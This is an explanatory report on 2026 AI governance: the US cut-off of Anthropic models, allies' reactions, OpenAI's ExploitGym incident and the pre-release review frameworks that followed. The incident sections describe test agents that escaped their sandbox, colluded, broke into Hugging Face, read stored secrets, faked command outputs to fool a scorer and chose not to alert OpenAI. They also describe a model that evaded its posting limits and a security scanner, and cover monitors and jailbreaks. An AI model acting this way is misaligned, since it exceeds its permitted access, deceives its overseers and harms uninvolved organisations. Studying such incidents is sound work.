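American companies had to consider their foreign employees' nationality as well as their jobs, which put those employees in an awkward position. Heise reports that international US companies were applying strict geographical rules to the use of Anthropic's models, and that JPMorgan Chase cut off access for its staff in Hong Kong. A rule based on office location is easy to enforce, but it doesn't match an order based on nationality. Lutnick's letter of 26 June ended the problem after two weeks for foreign staff at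 Anthropic and the listed organisations.

### Whether any ally had a warning

No public account mentions a warning to an allied government before the order. Britain was the most likely to get one, since its AI Security Institute had tested both models before their launch. But members of the House of Lords questioned a minister four days after the shutdown, and she did not mention a warning. According to the Lords record of 16 June 2026, she said only that Britain was "in touch with the US Government" and watching the situation closely, and she would not discuss American export-control decisions.

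The French AI and Digital Council, France's official advisory body on AI, describes the suspension in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) as unilateral and "without prior notice". That could refer to users rather than governments, but the council would have had reason to mention a warning to the French government.

US officials had time to warn allies. By Anthropic's account, about nine hours passed between the officials' demand for a withdrawal and the cut-off. The demand came in the evening, European time, and the allies' staffs were presumably already in touch about the summit, which opened on Monday. Officials may not have thought of the order as directed at allies. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* relays reports that the order was intended to make Anthropic withdraw the models entirely, not to target Britain or Europe.

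The British government then spent days lobbying for an exemption, which a source said had "zero chance", according to a Telegraph report recounted by City AM. The source made the remark anonymously to the newspaper, though some later reports presented it as a reply to Downing Street. The British government denied having asked for an exemption, according to ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a digest from an Australian think tank. American officials correctly predicted to reporters that any reversal would more likely be global than a favour to particular allies.

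### What the G7 agreed

On 14 June, before the summit, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters that "nobody's done anything wrong in this situation", but that countries would be doing wrong if they did not "build out and diversify" (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026). The European Commission called the danger from such models a "shared challenge" and, ASPI reports, argued that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners.

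At the opening dinner, delegates discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, mainly with Lutnick. The scheme would have exempted a limited number of countries or companies from the ban. Diplomats told Rose and colleagues that they expected no statement on it.

The heads of the leading AI companies joined the government leaders for lunch on the last day. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but criticised their reaction as "strictly nationalist", according to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026), an Associated Press report. He wanted the countries' security agencies to start cooperating first. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, said it was in the "mutual interest" of both sides that Europeans could safely use the best models, because European and American banks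 are connected, The National (2026) reported. She also praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for an international forum that would set testing standards and provide impartial analysis of risks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led coalition to set rules for AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that nothing binding resulted.

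The G7's written commitments on AI were limited. In their *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to keep discussing the risks and opportunities of AI, asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information about frontier models "as appropriate", and encouraged dialogue between cybersecurity agencies. The statement contains no commitment on access to models or on notice before a government withdraws one. The leaders did call on all countries to avoid arbitrary export restrictions, but in a passage about energy and other commodities. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, adds that leaders also agreed on impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. Anthropic and the US government had lacked such standards on 12 June.

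### After the summit

Macron expected progress on access within weeks. By 25 June, the EU had opened talks with the White House. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) noted that the EU had to go through the American government to regain access to an American company's model. The next day, Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" in the letter that restored Mythos 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that all of those partners were American.

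After the controls ended, the Commission said it looked forward to "intensifying" its discussions with Anthropic about Mythos. In the meantime it had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). That gave EU officials a second supplier, but both companies are under the US government. No published agreement requires the Commerce Department to tell allies before it cuts off access again.

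### Whether one country should decide

The first argument for leaving the decision to the country where a developer is based is speed. Anthropic and its executives are subject to American law, so the US government could give them an order the same day. No ally could have done that, and the EU's power to withdraw a model, which began in August, covers only the EU market. The host government may also hold secret evidence. If officials suspected that a China-linked group had got into Mythos, as one anonymous source claimed, telling a dozen other governments might have exposed how they knew. Withdrawal also protects people in other countries, since someone could use a jailbroken model against a hospital in Lyon as easily as one in Ohio.

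Speed is a good reason to let one government act first, but it doesn't justify telling no one else. A message to allied cyber agencies takes minutes, and US officials spent much of that Friday on the phone to Anthropic. The shutdown did not stay secret either, because Anthropic announced it more than an hour before access ended. Britain also had useful evidence. Its institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 before the launch, so its testers were among the few people outside Anthropic who could have judged how much Amazon's bypass mattered.

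The argument against national control is that it harms other countries, which have no say in the decision. Helen Toner, who directs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, told the Financial Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the government's aim, because allies were supposed to be using the models for cyber defence at that moment. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes also weakens the evidence governments need in a shared crisis. A week before the order, President Trump had signed a national security memorandum requiring that no commercial vendor be able to disable an AI system that US national security agencies depend on. Just Security observes that the government then made Anthropic disable models for allies, which the memorandum forbids vendors to do to the United States.

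American officials could reply that the interruption was short and that Americans lost access as well. A parliamentary answer from Singapore's digital ministry on 7 July partly supports them. MDDI (2026) said that advanced research and cybersecurity benefit from frontier models but make up a small share of demand, and that capable models were already available for most other uses. The reply works for a novelist who has to use an older model for 18 days, but less well for a water company that was checking its control software. It fails for the period after 26 June, when only American institutions had Mythos 5.

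The complaint justifies some rights for allies better than others. Advance notice would take almost no effort. A way to request an exemption would also have been practical, because Lutnick's list let in organisations by name, so he could have added Canada's cyber agency without Anthropic having to check anyone's nationality. A veto is harder to defend, since one reluctant government could keep a dangerous model online for everybody. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for something in between. He told Axios that strategic partners should be included so that countries apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

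The United States has its own reasons to listen to governments and users abroad. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026) compares the order to the Snowden affair, which happened while Kerry was acting commerce secretary. President Obama reassured Americans that one surveillance programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people abroad and led foreign customers to look for other suppliers. The comparison is imperfect because the June order involved no spying, but in both cases officials considered national security first and the effect on customers abroad only later. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that the abrupt cut-off showed officials no longer cared about the strategy behind their own programme for exporting American AI.

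### Channels that could carry a warning

Several international bodies could pass on a warning, but none of them can order a company to withdraw a model or keep it available.

The most suitable body is the network of AI safety institutes, which the United States, Britain, Japan and other governments launched in 2024 for joint research and testing. Its members have the staff to reproduce a jailbreak and compare results. But they cooperate voluntarily, and the network has no authority over them or over developers. Kerry wants the US government to use it for safety reviews of the most advanced models. National institutes can also lack authority over developers. In the Lords debate, one member asked for a law letting Britain's institute delay or prevent a dangerous launch. The minister answered that existing regulators were best placed to deal with the risks in their own sectors. Britain's institute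 could therefore find a flaw before release and still have to rely on the developer to act on it.

The G7 has no formal powers, as B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) explains. It mainly coordinates its members' policies. Its cyber expert group specialises in the financial system, so it could reach bank supervisors quickly but is less suited to reaching hospitals or power grid operators. The June statement gives the group no emergency duties.

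In early July an EU delegation was in the United States to settle the scope of a new technology dialogue, which officials expected to include frontier models. They had not yet decided how often the two sides would meet, so the dialogue was far from being a channel for emergencies. In the week after the shutdown, France and Canada signed an agreement to exchange and protect classified information, which is meant to support cooperation on AI and in other fields. The agreement would let them share secret evidence about a dangerous model, but neither government could withdraw an American model itself.

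A channel to China would matter for a different reason. If Chinese models had the same dangerous ability as an American model, withdrawing the American one would remove only part of the risk. Anthropic found in tests that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. In July, Chatham House saw promising signs of future talks between the American and Chinese governments, but thought their rivalry made agreement on safety hard to reach. It also listed emergency backchannels among the minimum requirements for global AI governance. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, due to open the following week, would give governments a place to discuss such arrangements but no power to impose them.

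### Attempts to depend less on American models

Many of the programmes that politicians cited after the shutdown predated it. The Commission had presented its plans for European chips, cloud services and AI computing in early June. Britain's £1.6 billion for "sovereign" AI consists of a £500 million fund for British companies and a £1.1 billion hardware plan, which ministers had already announced. Bitter counts hundreds of billions of dollars going into technological independence across the G7, but his examples include France's PROQCIMA, a programme for quantum computers, which would not replace Fable 5.

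New steps were smaller. Macron promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. Singapore's government said it would keep access to several models through partnerships with different providers. In the House of Lords, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, proposed that the institute lead the training of a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". The minister promised to take the idea to her department. A model on that budget might be useful for public services but would probably not match Mythos at finding software flaws.

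The French council warns that putting data centres in France would not stop the US government from cutting off American services hosted there. It recommends giving European suppliers preference in public contracts and reserving some publicly funded computing power for European frontier research. It also sees a chance to recruit foreign developers at American companies who were affected by the restrictions, but admits that France has few frontier AI jobs outside Mistral and AMI Labs.

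The Decoder reports that some European researchers want a huge joint investment in European models, while others think Europe cannot catch up and should secure access to foreign models through contracts and trade policy. A contract could guarantee refunds or a fallback model, but no developer can promise to disobey its own government. Only an agreement between governments would deal with an order like Lutnick's.

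Chinese open-weight models are a cheaper back-up that neither government can recall. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that they would be attractive in that role for some applications. He also thought no other country, including China, was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make the Trump administration hesitate.

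## July 2026: OpenAI's models break into another company during a test

About three weeks after Fable 5 came back online, the public learned that models OpenAI was testing in July 2026 had left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems by themselves. OpenAI alone decided what to switch off, but it did not realise that the models were its own until nine days after the intrusion began.

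The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale to the public, and a research model that only a few employees used and OpenAI never intended to release. Each model ran as many separate agents, which are copies of the model that use software tools to work through a task on their own.

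The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

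### Three missed warnings

OpenAI staff noticed something wrong three times before the attack, according to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised them that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. Responders took the service offline, rebuilt it and fixed the flaw they had found. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

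The advice on 27 June is the clearest known case in which someone considered stopping the test and chose not to. Continuing may have seemed reasonable, since a hacking test is bound to set off security alarms. But stopping would have caused little disruption, because no customers depended on the run.

On 5 July, the leaders in charge of the response did not understand that the agents were communicating with one another, or why that mattered. Another OpenAI team had seen signs of it almost six weeks earlier, so there was a long delay between discovery and report even within one company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report published the same day says only that they "could have".

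### Nine days to find the source

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents in the resumed tests regain unauthorised access to the internet |
| 11 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face begins |
| 13 July | The intrusion ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack and says it has told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
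| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises an alert about its own network |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its investigation with the attack on Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face contained the intrusion without knowing where it came from. It closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. METR found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish, and this may also have helped the attack fade.

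Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with other companies' hosted frontier models, but safeguards blocked them because the requests contained real attack code. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they could run on their own machines.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI says its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July so it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the same sequence, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

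Two of Reuters' sources said instead that OpenAI recognised its own agent only after Hugging Face's public post of 16 July, according to Fox Business' summary of the Reuters report, *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. Four people, including Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf, said that the companies did not communicate until 20 July. That conflicts with OpenAI's account of its inquiry on 17 July, unless Wolf and the others did not count a routine question from a customer. OpenAI told Reuters that the Reuters report contained inaccuracies but did not identify them to Fox Business.

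Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI got in touch about the attack, according to the same report. According to an account that circulated online, the FBI alerted OpenAI on 18 or 19 July. OpenAI's technical report doesn't mention an FBI alert, and the FBI declined to comment to Fox Business.

Hugging Face had evidence of harm in July but did not know which model was responsible, whereas in June officials had known from the first conversation which model worried them and which company to phone. In its notice, Hugging Face suggested a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one, and both guesses were wrong. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later wrote that the company had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated. Meanwhile, OpenAI was asking whether it was a victim, although it was the only company able to stop the agents at their source.

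Until 20 July, an official with emergency power to switch off a model would not have known which company to order. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that followed two days after OpenAI's disclosure, includes such a power. Mandatory reporting would not have helped much either, because the deadlines in the EU's code and the American state laws depend on what the developer knows or reasonably suspects, and OpenAI had not yet connected its tests with the attack.

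The two companies could probably have made the connection sooner by comparing technical traces. Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation, although it is unclear when. If victims had an agreed way to send such traces to every major developer, OpenAI could have searched its own records as soon as Hugging Face found the name.

### What OpenAI switched off

OpenAI first decided to stop the tests after an alert on 19 July about activity inside its own network, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The decision did not depend on knowing about that attack. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone, the company might have taken even longer to investigate.

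Five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. In that time, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Some of these belonged to the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

OpenAI then shut things down in stages:

- *20 July.* It blocked anyone from starting ExploitGym and cut most of the research environment's connections to the internet.
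- *23 July.* Staff reported that they had stopped all work with the research model's family and locked away its weights.
- *25 July.* OpenAI stopped all remaining training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.
- *29 July.* It found and shut down another checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research model. This may have been accurate for that model, but a closely related model was still running. Ten days passed between the first attempts to stop the test and the shutdown of the last known checkpoint. Anthropic, by contrast, had closed its service to Fable 5 users in under five hours. Accounting for every internal copy of a model may be harder than closing a public service, because researchers save many versions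 and use them in different projects.

OpenAI attributes the first measures to its incident responders and most later ones only to the company. The teams reported regularly to executives, and OpenAI briefed the board's Safety and Security Committee. The technical report does not name the person who ordered the research model's shutdown. In its plan for improving its procedures, OpenAI promises to "clarify decision rights" over pausing activity, isolating systems, notifying affected organisations and restoring service, which implies that its rules on these matters were unclear. The published plan does not specify who will hold each right.

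The company also slowed work on other models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that immediately after the incident, the company paused frontier models in research clusters if they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more secure way to run code fairly quickly and then reviewed each project separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Seetharaman of Reuters asked when the two weeks began, but OpenAI did not reply. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

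Anthropic also paused some training without a public order from any government. According to Fortune (2026), the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Both companies lost research time, but neither had to withdraw a product from customers.

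### Why GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on sale

OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol available to customers throughout and reports that the incident did not affect the availability of its products. Its technical report does not mention anyone considering a withdrawal.

Sol had a minor role in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), of the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated that it accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. But one Sol agent repeated an attack technique and ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied part of a private dataset to a public page, so Sol did more than pass messages between other agents.

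OpenAI treated the public version differently mainly because it had safeguards that were missing from the test. These include classifiers and standing instructions for the model to stay within its task. In OpenAI's coding tool, customers can also have a second model review risky actions before the first one carries them out. After the incident, OpenAI repeated parts of the test with the instructions and surrounding software from its public products. With these in place, attempts to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold.

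That result is good evidence that Sol is less likely to attack someone by accident when a customer gives it ordinary work. It is much weaker evidence about deliberate misuse, because it measures how often the model goes beyond its task, and a criminal could assign hacking as the task. OpenAI relies on its classifiers to guard against misuse. It says they would have flagged the high-risk answers in ExploitGym as unsafe, but a jailbreak could still get past them.

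The US government did not accept a similar argument for Fable 5 in June, although nobody had shown that Amazon's bypass caused harm. In July, OpenAI's models showed a dangerous capability and caused harm, but OpenAI had removed the public version's safeguards for the test, so nobody had needed to bypass them. Judged on capability alone, Sol would have been at least as strong a candidate for withdrawal as Fable 5, but OpenAI had good reason to leave it on sale if the standard was whether safeguards had failed.

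The attack on Hugging Face had ended a week before 20 July, so withdrawing Sol that day would not have stopped it. Withdrawal might still have protected people from customers who tried to use the same abilities. OpenAI's technical report did not include a separate assessment of that danger for Sol. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that safety experts saw the incident as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that its upcoming Astra models might have reached it.

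### The model OpenAI had already paused

On 20 July, the day it traced the attack to its own models, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes an earlier pause involving another unreleased model. That model was designed to work alone for very long periods, and about two months earlier it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry.

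During limited use inside OpenAI, staff gave the model a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only on Slack. The challenge's instructions called for posting on GitHub, and the model spent about an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its test environment, then posted there. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. In another task, the model bypassed a security scanner to look for other systems' private solutions.

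OpenAI paused internal access after such incidents. It built new tests from the failures and trained the model to retain its instructions over longer tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of the model's actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those it missed to be minor. Limited access had resumed "several weeks" before the post, which gives no date for the pause.

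OpenAI responded much better here than it did to the ExploitGym warnings, apparently at around the same time. The long-running model had few users, and OpenAI was watching them closely. In the ExploitGym tests, it did not run the monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI estimates that the current version of those monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. But it had already used what it learned from this incident to improve some of its monitoring, so the estimate may be too optimistic for a different kind of failure.

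### What outsiders could check

OpenAI invited two METR employees and Greenblatt to study the agents' behaviour. They worked at its offices for a total of six days and received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, which it needed to analyse so much text. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted a removal.

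The reviewers reached no conclusion on whether OpenAI detected the attack soon enough or responded well. Their agreement with the company excluded its safeguards, investigation and planned repairs from the review, and they did not see its technical report before publication. They also looked almost entirely at events from 7 to 13 July, so they did not assess the May warning or the response on 19 July. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of how its staff handled the warnings.

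Some of their findings still bear on detection. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked outputs, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The examples were small tests and easy to notice, and the agents mostly seemed to be trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. A company also can't count on its agents to alert it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did.

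METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar behaviour and, for deeper studies, to test what happens when developers remove parts of that data. This would help explain why the models acted as they did. Investigators would also need staff messages, alert records and interviews with the people on duty to explain why people let the test continue on 27 June.

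In June, the test continued unless someone found a reason to stop it. OpenAI has since reversed that rule for the most severe alerts. Its new monitoring system aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If the alert is among the most severe, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the alert.

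The rule covers training and tests that involve tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and other tool use by Astra models in research. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI has not published a similar deadline for withdrawing a model from customers.

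## June to December 2026: releases that wait for government approval

OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 Sol from general sale for two weeks at the US government's request, while officials tested it and decided which companies could use it. It went on general sale on 9 July 2026, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. After the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, officials increasingly tried to settle their doubts about a model before its release, when few customers depend on it. No US law requires developers to wait for the government's approval.

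### How OpenAI released GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company thought it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect to need official approval for each customer. The request came after the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy raised concerns. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that officials wanted intelligence agencies to have time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments got the model.

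On 26 June OpenAI opened a limited preview to about 20 companies. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*. In public, OpenAI wrote only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". The company explained that it sent names and the government gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's (2026) *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. The government had a veto if its negative feedback was enough to deny a company access.

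OpenAI argued that Sol was safe enough for a wider release. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one, so OpenAI placed it below the "Critical" threshold for hacking. The company had also used 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to look for weaknesses in its own system. It said the government's process should not become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems and from others. But OpenAI accepted the preview as the quickest route to a broad launch.

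That launch came 13 days later. CAISI ran additional tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the launch, and OpenAI announced it that night. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official objected to that description, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

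This disrupted customers much less than the June shutdown did. Most got a new model two weeks late, but nobody lost one they were already using.

### The unpublished framework

The June executive order had given officials until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for such reviews. They finished on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. On 4 August the White House briefed a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft on the framework. It does not plan to publish the text, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended or heard about the briefings.

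*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the framework. It reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. A developer may give the government such a model for up to 30 days before release. Officials want a version as close to launch-ready as possible, which makes sense because the safeguards on an early version may differ from those at release. But a serious fault found this late will probably delay the launch.

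Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and no single agency is in charge. CAISI tested GPT-5.6, but its role under the framework is unclear. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models qualify, and officials share the classified threshold for hacking ability with developers only "as appropriate". Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) adds that the government would keep the models in high-security environments and log who uses them. Employees' access would also be limited. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, which would significantly restrict how companies use unreleased models, but it could also mean government employees.

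Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, which is strange because a review before release is the only chance to stop such a model. The US government could not have made Chinese developers submit their models, but it could have invited American developers to do so. Some developers of open models worry that, if they are left out, customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

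It is also unclear which "trusted partners" will get models early and whether they can include foreign governments, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). America's allies asked for early access at the G7 summit in June.

### The fight over publication

The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued in early September. In its complaint, Protect Democracy (2026) argued the matter was urgent because new models were "moving through the secret review process now". On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found (60 pages). It did so despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

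The government did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a small site, summarises the list. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. In another 28 records, almost all emails, the government tells AI companies which trusted partners it has cleared for early access to a model. These records run from 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, to 17 September. They are the best public evidence that officials were approving customers and that they continued to do so for at least two months after GPT-5.6 went on general sale.

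The government is withholding the framework partly under an exemption for classified national security information. That is hard to reconcile with what a White House official told Axios in August. Explaining why the framework would stay private, the official said that things being unclassified doesn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

More than two dozen organisations asked President Trump to publish it, in a letter of 9 September led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories ranged from the liberal Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts, but wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public. They also argued that rules known only to the largest companies disadvantage smaller ones.

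Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn what the testers overlook. These risks don't apply to the names of the offices involved, how long each step takes or how to contest a result, which would be of very little use to an attacker.

### Later releases

Google announced on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, 2026, *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Anthropic promised on 30 June to give agencies early access to major new models, so its later releases presumably went through some review too.

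OpenAI's Astra was a more obvious candidate than any of these, because the company had placed it at the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI had released it by early September, when Semafor cited the release as one reason for the growing pressure to publish the framework. It is unclear what officials tested, how long they took or whether they asked OpenAI to delay. The emails about trusted partners cover this period, but the government's list does not identify the models.

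### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

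1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and after release, including for hacking, biological and chemical risks. It also ensures that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company acts on them.

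The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. The accord also had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published the first ones (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
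| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical controls on safety |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the board committee to check compliance |

The auditors have no deadline, so a company could meet all of its deadlines before anyone outside it has checked whether its controls work.

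As Mascellino and Stan describe them, none of these commitments covers withdrawing a model already in use. A company must fix the problems it finds, but the accord lets it decide whether and when to do so by withdrawing the model. The commitments also do not require a company to name an emergency contact, although officials had struggled to reach Dario Amodei by phone on 12 June. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, although their cloud services also have to cut off access when a developer withdraws a model.

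A separate project, run by the administration's AI task force, comes closer to an emergency channel. In October the task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their models. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the order followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. One of the task force's vice chairs, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). With such a system, Amazon's chief executive might not have had to raise a jailbreak in June during a call about something else. But the system would carry warnings only from companies to officials.

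The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It has commissioned a report whose topics include "model control and accountability", which could cover withdrawing a model. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

### Licensing or voluntary cooperation

Critics on the left and right say the government now licenses frontier models without a law that allows it to. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The paper calls the framework voluntary "in name only" because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic in June. The think tank worries most that officials could abuse this power, for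 example by secretly approving the Republican Party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democrats', or by holding up one company's model while a favoured rival launched its own.

The free-market R Street Institute starts from the opposite position but reaches a similar conclusion. It notes that Trump dropped a planned 90-day review after the industry objected, then issued an order that set the review at 30 days and ruled out mandatory approval. It considers the export controls on Fable 5 to be the kind of approval requirement he had ruled out, imposed with even less procedure.

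Some critics want the government to be able to block a dangerous model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June order "the worst version" of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the release. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants Congress to set the conditions.

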